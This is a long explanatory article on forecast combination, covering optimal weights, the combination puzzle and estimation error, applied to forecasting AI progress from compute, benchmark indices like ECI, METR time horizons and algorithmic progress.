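# Combining indicators or using the best one: forecast combination in technology and AI forecasting

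## What is being forecast, from which indicators, and what counts as winning

Forecast combination replaces several forecasts of the same quantity with one weighted average. In a famous early case, Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight, made at a 1906 competition, was remarkably close to the true weight. Bates and Granger popularised the idea among statisticians in a 1969 paper. By 2021, nearly 14% of published papers on forecasting dealt with forecast combination, according to *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022).

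Anyone who forecasts progress in artificial intelligence (AI) must choose early on between combining forecasts and picking the best one. Suppose a forecast of human-level systems gives 2034 when based on growth in the computing power used to train AI models, 2029 when based on rising test scores, and 2031 when based on the pace of algorithmic improvement. The forecaster can average the dates and say 2031, or choose one series, defend that choice, and ignore the others.

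A disagreement of this kind arose in 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, worked inside the company from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's own index of test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. A forecaster who extended the compute trend would have missed the speed-up, while one who extended the new test-score trend would have predicted every milestone sooner, perhaps too soon, since METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders are poorly placed to judge because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October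 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast, for now, is a single number for something not yet known. Its error is the forecast minus the outcome. An indicator is a measured series from which someone makes a forecast. Take two indicators, A and B, and an index that gains 10, 14 and 12 points in three successive years (all the numbers are invented):

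- A gives forecasts of 13, 15 and 14, so its errors are +3, +1 and +2.
- B gives forecasts of 12, 14 and 10, so its errors are +2, 0 and −2.
- The simple average of the two gives 12.5, 14.5 and 12, so its errors are +2.5, +0.5 and 0.

Bias is the mean error, which is +2 for A and zero for B. Variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean, which is 0.67 for A and 2.67 for B. B is therefore right on average, but its errors vary more than A's. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, and it equals the bias squared plus the variance. That gives 4 + 0.67 = 4.67 for A and 0 + 2.67 = 2.67 for B. The square root of the MSE (the RMSE) is measured in index points, and is about 2.2 for A and 1.6 for B.

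B is therefore better on MSE. But a forecaster who had seen enough of A's record to know its bias could subtract two points from A every year, which would make it much better than B. Which indicator is best thus depends on how much the forecaster knows about their faults.

The simple average has an MSE of 2.17, lower than that of either indicator. The gain from averaging depends largely on the error correlation, which measures how closely two sets of errors move together on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 0.5, so the two indicators tend to miss in the same direction, but some of their errors still cancel. Ideally, the forecasts would fall on opposite sides of the true value, but Wang and colleagues note that this rarely happens because forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods.

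### The indicators

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Forecasting models that project AI progress from processing power, investment in hardware and training capacity are called "compute-centric". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), counts compute trends among the inputs with real predictive signal, because those trends follow from the economics of hardware. However, compute is an input to AI development and doesn't measure what the resulting models can do. Some compute figures also cover more than training. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that additions of AI computing capacity double every nine months, or grow about 2.5-fold a year, but much of that capacity runs finished models for users.

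Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, measure output. They often provide only a short series for forecasting, because scores near 0% or 100% barely distinguish one model from another. The RAND review finds that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. A forecaster who wants a longer series has to join several benchmarks or change the unit of measurement.

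The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes the first route. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, built it from 41 benchmarks, and links them through the models that have taken more than one. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different papers: Epoch AI estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, so that success on a hard benchmark counts for more. One scale can stand for so many tests because the tests rank models alike. Across 17 benchmarks Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. (That is a correlation of scores. It does not tell a forecaster how far two forecasts will go wrong together.)

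The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model as results come in, so an old model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. The outcome used to judge a forecast may therefore change after the forecast is made. ECI also already combines scores, though not forecasts, so a forecaster who uses it as the best single indicator is still relying on a combination, one made by Epoch.

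METR's time horizon changes the unit instead. It is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, and timed skilled people on the majority. They ran each AI model on the tasks and fitted a curve for its chance of success:

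p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A regression of the logarithm of h on each model's release date showed h doubling every 207 days over 2019–2025.

Errors in these horizons are correlated across models. If the task set happens to contain easy tasks of a given length, every model's horizon comes out too long, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon. But the slope can also mislead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that difficulty hardly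 rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on the chart. A trend fitted across that range includes some doublings that required little improvement. At the longest horizons, there are too few tests that are hard enough, and METR's own staff describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

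Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute that developers need to reach a fixed level of capability. If reaching some score took nine units of compute last year and takes three today, algorithms improved threefold. Multiplying growth in compute by algorithmic progress gives growth in effective compute, so a developer who uses four times the compute with algorithms three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. Researchers can't measure algorithmic progress directly. They estimate it from how much compute went into various models and how well those models scored, so errors in the compute figures or the scores carry over into the estimate.

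The last indicator is release date. Kwa and colleagues' trend and Epoch's trend for ECI both have it on the horizontal axis, and neither includes compute or algorithms. Release date works as an indicator because compute and scores have risen over time and algorithms have improved, and it is easy to measure correctly. But it doesn't show why scores rise, so a forecaster using only release date in early 2024 could not have foreseen the faster growth that followed the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) in September 2024. Since then, Epoch AI estimates, the highest ECI score has grown by 14 points a year, against 6 for models of the older type.

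### Next year's score, or the date of an event

Some AI forecasts can be checked within a year. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on ECI in June 2026, and a forecaster who extended the slope of 14 points a year from there would have expected a record of about 168 by early November. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, so the forecast was about 6 points too low. Bogaart and colleagues also place that score above the earlier trend. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so the miss is fairly large. Part of it may be noise, since Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone runs from 159 to 166. Each year will add another such error, which gives the indicator a track record.

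"AI timelines", by contrast, are forecasts of when a milestone will arrive, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define mainly as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. AGI has not yet arrived, and they note that the field has no resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration. So we cannot calculate the MSE of a forecast of AGI's arrival date or the correlation between two such forecasts' errors, and we cannot identify the best indicator in hindsight.

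The wording of the milestone can matter more than any indicator. In a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, cited in the RAND review, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text under human direction, according to its preface.) These dates are forecasts of different milestones, so averaging them would not be forecast combination. Many published "AGI dates" also differ in what they refer to, though less visibly, and a forecaster has to sort them by definition before averaging any.

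An indicator yields a date only once someone has decided which value counts as arrival. In the case of the time horizon, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. A month of work is 167 hours, about 91 times as long, so reaching it takes 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that happens in December 2028. Kwa and colleagues also fitted the 2024 models alone and got a doubling time of 143 days, which brings the date forward to November 2027. Raising the threshold from a month of work to a year adds 3.6 doublings and moves the two dates to January 2031 and spring 2029. That is a delay of more than a year at either rate, at least as large as the difference the doubling time made with the one-month threshold. Data on past horizons, however plentiful, cannot determine which threshold is right.

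The series and the milestone may also diverge. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they already have. On his reading of data from inside OpenAI and Google, the real research tasks that AI can handle are far shorter than METR's benchmark implies, and their length grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the METR chart suggest. If he is right, a forecaster could predict next year's benchmark horizon perfectly and still be wrong by years about the date of AGI.

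Evidence on whether to average indicators or choose the best one comes from quantities with a track record, such as next year's index score, but the forecasts people most want to combine are for dates with no such record, like the arrival of AGI. Applying the evidence to those dates assumes that the indicators that track ECI well also track progress toward AGI.

### Three ways to win

In their review, Wang and colleagues make three claims for combining forecasts. Combined forecasts are substantially better on average than the forecasts that go into them. With the right weights, a combination has an error variance no greater than its best member's. Combining also reduces the risk that comes with picking a single "best" forecast. Each claim compares the combination with a different forecast: the typical member, the best member in hindsight, and the member the forecaster would have chosen in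 advance.

The table gives invented errors, in index points, for three indicators and their simple average over four years. It also gives each indicator's MSE in earlier years, the only part a forecaster would have had at the start of year 1.

| Forecast from | MSE in earlier years | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | MSE, years 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trend | 4 | −5 | −4 | −6 | −3 | 21.5 |
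| Benchmark trend | 6 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1.0 |
| Algorithmic progress | 9 | +3 | −3 | +1 | −4 | 8.75 |
| Simple average | – | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 3.25 |

The typical member has an MSE of 10.4, the mean of the three, while the equal-weight average has an MSE of 3.25. Equal weights always at least match the typical member, because the square of an average error is never larger than the average of the squared errors. A report that averaging "improved on the individual forecasts" may mean no more than this, so only the size of the improvement is informative.

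The average loses to the best member in hindsight, 3.25 to 1.0. Wang and colleagues' second claim is still true, but it is about the expected error of a combination with optimal weights. A forecaster can calculate those weights with Bates and Granger's formula if the forecasts are unbiased and the variances and correlations of their errors are known. Over four years, an indicator may do best by luck, and the more indicators the table includes, the luckier the winner is likely to have been. Losing to that winner is not a serious failure, since nobody could have known in year 1 which indicator would win.

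In year 1, the forecaster could have looked at the earlier record and chosen the compute trend, which had the lowest MSE. That choice would have produced an error of 21.5, more than six times the average's 3.25. This comparison matters most to someone deciding what to do, but it is also the easiest to rig, because the result depends on the rule for choosing an indicator. If the benchmark trend had had the best earlier record, the same rule would have picked it, and the average would have lost. A fair test has to fix the rule beforehand and apply it only to data that existed at the time. Someone who says in late 2026 that benchmarks were always the series to trust, after a year in which they outran compute, fails this test because they chose the series after seeing the results.

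## When an average is more accurate than its best member

Whether the average of two unbiased forecasts is more accurate than the better one depends on the relative size of their errors and how correlated those errors are. Bates and Granger's formula uses these two quantities to weight the forecasts.

### Optimal weights for two forecasts

Suppose a benchmark trend and a compute trend each give a forecast of next year's index score. Both are unbiased, so the MSE of each is the square of its error standard deviation. Let s1 be the standard deviation for the better forecast, s2 the one for the worse, and c the error correlation. If the forecaster puts weight w on the better forecast and 1 − w on the other, the combined error is the same weighted average of the two errors, and its MSE is

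w²s1² + (1 − w)²s2² + 2w(1 − w)c·s1·s2

The first two terms explain why averaging helps: a weight of one half leaves only a quarter of each variance. The third term adds back whatever the two forecasts get wrong together. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger’s Contributions to Forecasting*, sets out the next step, which is to choose the w that makes the sum smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal weight on the better forecast,

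w* = (s2² − c·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2c·s1·s2)

and putting that weight back into the sum gives

MSE* = s1²s2²(1 − c²) / (s1² + s2² − 2c·s1·s2)

Subtracting this from the MSE of the better forecast shows the gain:

s1² − MSE* = s1²(s1 − c·s2)² / (s1² + s2² − 2c·s1·s2)

The numerator is a square, and the denominator is the variance of the gap between the two errors, so the gain is never negative. It is zero only when c = s1/s2. At that correlation, the worse forecast behaves like the better one with unrelated noise added, so it adds no information. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, describes this as the only case in which combining cannot help, because one forecast is already optimal and takes a weight of 1.

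If the correlation is higher than s1/s2, the worse forecast gets a negative weight, because it tends to miss in the same direction as the better one, but by more. For example, if s1 = 1, s2 = 1.5 and c = 0.8, then when the better forecast is one point too high, the worse one is on average 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points too high. If the better forecast is 160 and the worse one is 162, both are probably too high. The optimal weights of 1.24 and −0.24 give 159.5, which is below both forecasts.

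A negative weight is risky when the correlation is uncertain. If the forecaster uses weights of 1.24 and −0.24 but the true correlation is 0.5, the MSE is 1.21, worse than the 1.00 for the better forecast alone.

### The stricter condition for equal weights

The guarantee covers optimal weights only. With equal weights the MSE is (s1² + s2² + 2c·s1·s2)/4, and this is below s1² only if s2² + 2c·s1·s2 is below 3s1². Dividing by s1² and writing r for s2/s1, the simple average beats the better forecast only if

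c < (3 − r²) / (2r)

When the two forecasts are equally accurate, r is 1 and the limit on the correlation is 1, so the average beats both unless their errors are identical. The limit falls quickly as the gap in accuracy grows. It is 0.25 when the worse forecast's errors are 1.5 times as large as the better one's, and zero when they are about 1.73 times as large. When they are three or more times as large, the average can't beat the better forecast at any correlation.

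The table uses s1 = 1 and s2 = 1.5, so the better forecast alone has an MSE of 1.00 and the worse one 2.25.

| Error correlation | Optimal weight, better forecast | Optimal weight, worse forecast | MSE, optimal weights | MSE, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
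| 0.8 | 1.24 | −0.24 | 0.95 | 1.41 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a forecaster who knew the optimal weights would gain only 4% over the better forecast, while one who took a simple average would lose 19%.

But this assumes that the forecaster knows which forecast is better. Picking one by coin toss gives an expected MSE of 1.63, which is worse than every figure in the equal-weights column. At a correlation of 0.8, picking beats averaging only if the forecaster has more than a 67% chance of choosing the better forecast, and at 0.5 the chance must be above 85%.

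### More than two forecasts

Bates and Granger worked with pairs. Newbold and Granger extended the method to any number of forecasts in 1974, as Wang and colleagues recount. For m forecasts, the variances and covariances of the errors form a square table, the matrix Σ. Its diagonal holds the variances, and each other cell holds the product of two standard deviations and their correlation. With **1** standing for a column of m ones, the optimal weights and their MSE are

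w* = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)  and  MSE* = 1 / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)

With optimal weights, the MSE can't exceed that of the best member, because giving that member all the weight is one of the options. With equal weights, the MSE is the mean of all m² cells in Σ, so the average beats its best member when that mean is smaller than the smallest variance.

Adding an indicator therefore doesn't always improve a simple average. Suppose the two forecasts above have uncorrelated errors, and a third is added whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 and are uncorrelated with the others. The optimal MSE drops from 0.69 to 0.59, but the equal-weight MSE stays at 0.81 because the third forecast's large errors offset the benefit of averaging one more forecast.

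If all m forecasts have the same variance s² and every pair has the same correlation c, the equal-weight MSE is s²(c + (1 − c)/m). With s = 1 and c = 0.5, the MSE is 0.75 for two forecasts, 0.67 for three and 0.60 for five. No number of forecasts brings it below 0.50, because averaging reduces only the errors that the forecasts don't share.

### Bates and Granger's own examples

Bates and Granger started from Barnard's 1963 comparison of two sets of forecasts for monthly airline passenger miles in 1953. One set came from exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. The other came from the then-new Box–Jenkins method, which models how each value depends on earlier values and errors. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the errors. The mean squared error was 196 for smoothing, 188 for Box–Jenkins and 150 for their simple average,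 which was 20% lower than the figure for the method that proved more accurate.

The equal-weight condition explains why the average was more accurate than either method. The two methods were almost equally accurate (r is about 1.02), so averaging would have helped at any error correlation up to about 0.96, and the correlation in the table is only about 0.56. In July, for example, smoothing was 24 too high and Box–Jenkins 10 too low, so the average was only 7 too high. Optimal weights, roughly 0.53 and 0.47, would have made almost no difference, since they also give an MSE of 150.

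Twelve months of one series is thin evidence, and combining wasn't even the largest improvement available. The average tended to miss in the same direction for months at a time. Liu and Vasnev added half of each month's error to the next month's forecast, and the MSE fell from 150 to 103. (In their tests on a survey of US economic forecasters, this benefit had largely disappeared at a horizon of four quarters, so it offers little to someone forecasting AI several years ahead.)

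In their 1969 paper, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001), Bates and Granger argued for keeping the worse of two forecasts because it nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may draw on variables that the other forecast ignores, or it may assume a different relationship between the same variables. They warned that in the second case, combining the forecasts does not always improve on the better one.

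Their second example shows how small the gain can be in that case. They fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to an output index for gas, electricity and water. Clements reports a re-analysis of the yearly forecasts for 1950–65, each made from earlier years only. The squared errors summed to 263.3 for the straight line and 84.4 for the exponential. A combination with a weight of 0.16 on the straight line reduced the sum to 78.8, 7% better than the best member. But that weight was calculated from the full set of errors, so nobody could have known it in advance. Equal weights would have given about 110, much worse than the exponential alone. With r at about 1.77, the condition requires a negative correlation, and the actual correlation was about 0.3.

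Even the 7% gain came largely from offsetting biases, since the exponential forecasts were too high on average and the straight-line forecasts were too low. When the re-analysis corrected each forecast by the mean of its own past errors, the exponential's sum fell to 77.0, below that of the combination. Giving the straight line any positive weight then increased the sum, and its optimal weight was −0.22. Someone who fits a line and an exponential to one benchmark series faces much the same problem and should check each for bias before averaging them.

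### The wider record, and what it compares

Twenty years after Bates and Granger, Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 publications and called the results "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining makes forecasts more accurate. He also found that simple averages often did well against more complicated methods. The finding that they often beat estimated weights is called the combination puzzle. The studies he reviewed made different comparisons, so his conclusion doesn't establish that averages usually beat their best member.

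One large test in his review is the M-competition, in which researchers applied many forecasting methods to 1,001 economic series. The simple average did well against the individual methods across most types of series. Because the comparison is with the whole field of methods, it is better evidence about the risk of choosing one method for everything than about any single series, where some method may well have beaten the average.

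In *Combining Forecasts*, Armstrong (2001) reviews 30 studies of forecasts made before the outcomes were known. Equally weighted averages reduced error by an average of 12.5% relative to the typical member, with reductions ranging from 3% to 24%. He says only that combined forecasts were "sometimes" more accurate than the best member under ideal conditions.

These two findings are compatible. With s1 = 1, s2 = 1.5 and a correlation of 0.5, the simple average has an RMSE of 1.09. That is 13% below the two forecasts' mean RMSE of 1.25, a reduction about the size of Armstrong's average gain, but 9% above the better forecast's RMSE of 1.00.

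An average can improve on its typical member by the same amount and also beat its best member. Armstrong cites a study by Weinberg of attendance at 15 performing-arts events. A statistical model was off by 31.2% on average and the events' managers by 34.8%, while the simple average of the two forecasts was off by 28.9%. Its error was 12% smaller than the typical member's and 7% smaller than the best member's. The model and the managers were close in accuracy, as in the airline example.

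A study in Armstrong's review also suggests how strongly professional forecasters' errors correlate. Batchelor and Dua studied 22 economists and found that averaging two of them reduced the MSE by 9.2% on average, and averaging ten reduced it by 16.4%. Under the equal-correlation formula, the reduction is (1 − c)(1 − 1/m), so both results imply an error correlation c of about 0.82. At that correlation, the simple average of two forecasters beats the better one only if the worse one's RMSE is no more than about 10% larger. Averaging any number of economists would reduce the MSE by at most about 18%.

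The correlation was lower, and the gain larger, when the economists used different assumptions or methods. Lobo and Nair found the same pattern in forecasts of company earnings. Combining two sets of analysts' judgments cut the average percentage error by 0.6% relative to the typical member, combining two extrapolations cut it by 2.1%, and combining a judgment with an extrapolation cut it by 5.2%. This is a reason to choose AI indicators based on different data over several versions of the same trend.

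Picking the best member in advance is realistic only if past accuracy lasts. Armstrong reports that among 12 economic forecasting services, those that ranked higher in 1971 tended to rank lower in 1972. But in 111 series from the M-competition, the methods that did better in one test also did better in the next. He therefore recommends equal weights unless there is strong evidence that one method is more accurate.

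### Putting the indicators into one model

A forecaster who has the underlying data can put all the indicators into one statistical model instead of averaging separate forecasts. Economists call this combining information, as opposed to combining forecasts.

The case for using one model is that averaging can lose some of what the forecasters know. Suppose both forecasters see a trend that points to a gain of 10 index points. One also has compute data that justify adding 4 points, and the other has data on algorithms that justify adding 2. If the two adjustments are independent and both are right, the full forecast is 16. But the forecasters predict 14 and 12, and the average is only 13 because it counts the shared trend in full and each private adjustment by half. Wallis, following Granger, shows that a weighted average of the two forecasts, with weights that sum to one, generally cannot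 recover the full forecast. A forecaster who also knows the shared forecast can recover the full one by adding the two individual forecasts and subtracting the shared one: 14 + 12 − 10 = 16.

Effective compute is a simple model of this type. If compute grows fourfold and better algorithms add a threefold gain, effective compute grows twelvefold, because each factor covers a different part of the same progress. Averaging the two on a logarithmic scale gives only about 3.5-fold growth. The shortfall is smaller for a forecaster who has fitted past scores to compute alone, since the fitted slope will already include some of the gain from algorithms.

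A single model that uses every predictor can forecast less accurately than an average of smaller models because it has more coefficients to estimate. *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?* (Huang and Lee, 2010) compares a regression on all the predictors with an average of smaller regressions that each use some of them. For a regression with k predictors and T past observations, estimating the coefficients adds roughly σ²k/T to the mean squared error, where σ² is the variance of the part of the outcome that the predictors can't explain. The smaller regressions leave out relevant variables, but they have fewer coefficients to estimate. Huang and Lee show that the average can therefore be more accurate even when the large model has the right form. This is more likely when T is small, when σ² is large, or when the predictors are strongly correlated.

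Suppose two predictors have equal effects, with a rise of one standard deviation in either adding one point to the outcome, and σ is also one point. Under Huang and Lee's approximation, equal weights beat the full regression only with fewer than about 7 observations if the predictors have a correlation of 0.5, but with up to about 110 if the correlation is 0.9. At the higher correlation, the regression has great difficulty separating the two predictors' effects, and the smaller models lose little accuracy by omitting one predictor because the other largely substitutes for it.

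If the large model also omits something important, the average can be more accurate no matter how much data there is. Huang and Lee give the example of forecasting economic growth without data on research and development spending.

They then used both approaches to forecast the equity premium, the return on shares above that on a safe asset, at monthly, quarterly and annual intervals. The 12 predictors included valuation ratios and interest rates. To make the comparison fairer, they also tested versions of the single model that used principal components, which compress many predictors into a few summary series and so leave fewer coefficients to estimate. Averages with equal or nearly equal weights were generally the most accurate. They beat every version of the single model and did substantially better than a forecast that repeated the historical mean.

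That compares averages with single models that use all the predictors, so it doesn't show that averages beat the best individual predictor. The equity premium is also very noisy, which favours averaging under Huang and Lee's formula. AI forecasters share two of the conditions that favour averaging, since they have few yearly observations and several indicators that have risen together. But Huang and Lee assume predictors that fluctuate around a stable level, so their mathematics applies more naturally to yearly growth rates of compute or benchmark scores than to the rising series.

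## Choosing the weights when past errors are few

The optimal weights depend on variances and correlations that a forecaster has to estimate from past errors. Someone who has made and scored a yearly forecast of an AI index since 2023 has only three or four errors to work from.

Economists have much longer records, yet their best combinations often make little use of them. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, forecast economic growth in seven developed countries from quarterly data for 1959–1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. They made a separate forecast from each predictor and combined the forecasts in several ways. On average, the individual forecasts did worse than an autoregression, which forecasts growth from its own past values, and their accuracy varied over time and between countries. The combinations often beat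 the autoregression. The most successful combinations, such as the simple mean, were the least sensitive to how well each forecast had done recently.

This is again the combination puzzle, which Stock and Watson named. It is a puzzle because past accuracy should be useful information, so weights based on it should beat weights that ignore it.

The puzzle does not appear in every study. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in a paper also called *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights and found two that were more accurate than the simple average. But simple rules have continued to do well against much newer methods. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series in the M4 forecasting competition.

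### What it costs to estimate weights

*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the puzzle to the inaccuracy of weights computed from a limited record. This inaccuracy can worsen the forecast by more than the optimal weights would improve it.

The size of the cost follows from treating the choice of weights as a regression. If two forecasts have errors e1 and e2, and the second gets weight w, the combined error is

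e1 − w(e1 − e2)

Choosing w to minimise the average square of this expression means regressing the first forecast's errors on the gaps between the two. The part of e1 that the gaps don't explain is the error of the optimal combination, and its variance is MSE*. With m forecasts there are m − 1 gaps, so there are m − 1 weights to estimate, and the last weight is one minus their sum.

For two forecasts and T past errors, the estimated weight misses the optimal one by a random amount. The variance of that miss is about MSE*/(T·V), where V is the variance of the gap. When the forecaster makes the next forecast, the miss multiplies a new gap, which also has variance V. The two Vs cancel, so the inaccurate weight adds about MSE*/T to the expected squared error. Each additional forecast adds the same amount again, which gives

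expected MSE with estimated weights ≈ MSE* × (1 + (m − 1)/T)

If the errors are unbiased, normally distributed and independent from one period to the next, regression theory gives an exact result for any T above m:

expected MSE with estimated weights = MSE* × (1 + (m − 1)/(T − m))

The exact increase in error from estimating the weights is higher because the gaps in a short record may happen to be small, and small gaps make the estimates imprecise. The increase is under 4% of MSE* with two forecasts and 30 past errors, but 200% with five forecasts and seven past errors.

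Even 41 years of quarterly data are a short record when there are many forecasts to combine. Estimating optimal weights for Stock and Watson's 73 forecasts from 164 quarterly errors would add 72/91, or 79%, to the MSE. The gain from weighting would have to be very large to make up for that.

Equal weights add no estimation error, but they are usually not optimal. They beat estimated weights when their MSE exceeds MSE* by a smaller proportion than (m − 1)/(T − m). Wallis notes that competing forecasts often have similar error variances, in which case using equal weights instead of the optimal ones may raise the MSE less than estimating the weights would.

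### Random weights

Bates and Granger derived their formula as though the weights were fixed numbers. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, derive the accuracy of a combination whose weights are random because they are estimated from data. With such weights, a combination of unbiased forecasts is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, or to have a variance no greater than that of the best single forecast.

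The bias equals the covariance between the weight on the first forecast and the gap between the two forecasts. Suppose the true value is 160 and the forecasts are equally likely to be 162 and 158 or 158 and 162, so each is right on average. If the estimation method gives a weight of 0.7 to whichever forecast is higher, the combination is 160.8 in both cases, which is 0.8 too high.

This can happen when the forecaster uses the same data to make the forecasts and to estimate the weights. If the weights are independent of the new forecasts, the bias disappears but the extra variance remains. Claeskens and colleagues show that, for two forecasts, this extra variance equals the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap, the same product as in the regression argument above.

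Simulations by Claeskens and colleagues suggest that the variance matters much more than the bias. They closely followed a design by Smith and Wallis, in which each value of a series depends on the two values before it. One forecast uses only the latest value, and the other only the value before that. They generated 30 observations, estimated the weights and forecast the next value, and repeated this a million times for each version of the series. The squared bias was negligible in every version.

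In one set of versions the two forecasts were equally accurate, so equal weights were optimal and any difference came only from estimating the weights. Estimated weights raised the error variance by 3–4% in most of these versions, close to the 3.8% (1/26) that the formula gives for weights computed from 28 errors, as in the simulation.

Estimated weights did better than equal weights where the forecasts differed widely in accuracy. In the most unequal version, they reduced the error variance by about 16%, from 2.71 to 2.28. Equal weights are therefore not always best, even though estimating weights introduces error. With 28 errors and only two forecasts, that added error is small enough for a moderate gain to exceed it.

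Smith and Wallis also suggest that the puzzle is sometimes too small to matter. They re-examined Stock and Watson's 2003 study, *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?*, and concluded that the simple average's advantage there had "no practical significance" (quoted in Claeskens and colleagues). When many forecasts each get a small weight, moderate changes to the weights barely alter the combined forecast.

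### Three forecasts and a short record

In an invented example, three unbiased forecasts of next year's index score have error standard deviations of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, and each pair has an error correlation of 0.6. The best single forecast has an MSE of 1.00, and equal weights give 1.12. The optimal weights are 0.73, 0.29 and −0.02, which give an MSE of 0.92.

A forecaster who knew all this would use the optimal weights and gain 8% over the best forecast. But with seven past errors, the weight on the best forecast has a standard deviation of 0.53 around its true value of 0.73. Estimates of 0.2 and 1.2 would both be unremarkable. The expected MSE is

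0.92 × (1 + 2/4) = 1.38

This is 23% worse than equal weights. With 20 past errors it falls to 0.92 × (1 + 2/17) = 1.03. Estimated weights beat equal weights once there are 13 past errors, and beat the best single forecast once there are 27. With yearly forecasts, collecting that many errors takes 13 and 27 years.

With four past errors, about as many as the yearly AI forecaster has, the expected MSE is 2.76, which is higher than that of the worst of the three forecasts. The number of AI systems with data for every indicator limits the record further. Making the one-year-ahead forecast every quarter produces more errors, but not four times as much information, because consecutive forecasts cover mostly the same months and one surprise affects several errors in a row. The formula assumes independent errors, so for these overlapping forecasts it would understate the error added by estimating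 the weights.

It also assumes unbiased forecasts. A forecaster who uses the average past error to correct a suspected bias in the combination must estimate one more number, which raises the error added by estimation to roughly m/T. The correction is still a good idea if the bias is large, as it was for the straight-line and exponential forecasts of the utilities index.

### Picking one indicator is also estimation

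Using only the forecast with the best record is also a way of choosing weights from the same few errors, because it gives that forecast a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero.

In the example, the three forecasts have true MSEs of 1.00, 1.44 and 2.25. In records of seven errors, the second has a lower MSE than the best one 28% of the time, and the third does 11% of the time, so the expected MSE of the pick is between 1.12 and 1.26, depending on how often both weaker forecasts beat the best one in the same record. After seven errors, picking is safer than estimating weights, but no better than averaging.

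After 20 errors, the second forecast looks better than the best one only 16% of the time, and the third only 2%. The expected MSE of the chosen forecast is 1.07 to 1.09, which is lower than with equal weights (1.12) but now higher than with estimated weights (1.03).

In *To combine or not to combine*, Hibon and Evgeniou (2005) compared picking a single forecast with combining several on the 3,003 series of the M3 forecasting competition. They found that the best individual forecasts did as well on average as the best combinations, which challenges the belief that combining is inherently more accurate. But they picked the best in hindsight, so they say the finding "lacks practical value".

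So the case for combining depends more on the risk of choosing badly than on how well the best possible combination would perform. In *Averages of Forecasts*, Makridakis and Winkler (1983) averaged different numbers of forecasting methods. As they included more methods, the averages became more accurate and the choice of methods mattered less.

An indicator's good record may also not last. In research on asset prices as predictors of growth and inflation, Stock and Watson's *Forecasting Output and Inflation* found that an indicator's success in one period seemed unrelated to its usefulness in a later one. Where this is true, even a long record doesn't help in choosing an indicator, though the M-competition results suggest that it isn't true everywhere.

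### When past accuracy doesn't last

Estimation error falls as the record grows. But if the forecasts' relative accuracy changes, the optimal weights change too, and a long record may give a precise estimate of outdated weights. Stock and Watson found the success of the simple mean hard to explain with a theory that assumes a stable environment, and thought this kind of instability might be part of the explanation.

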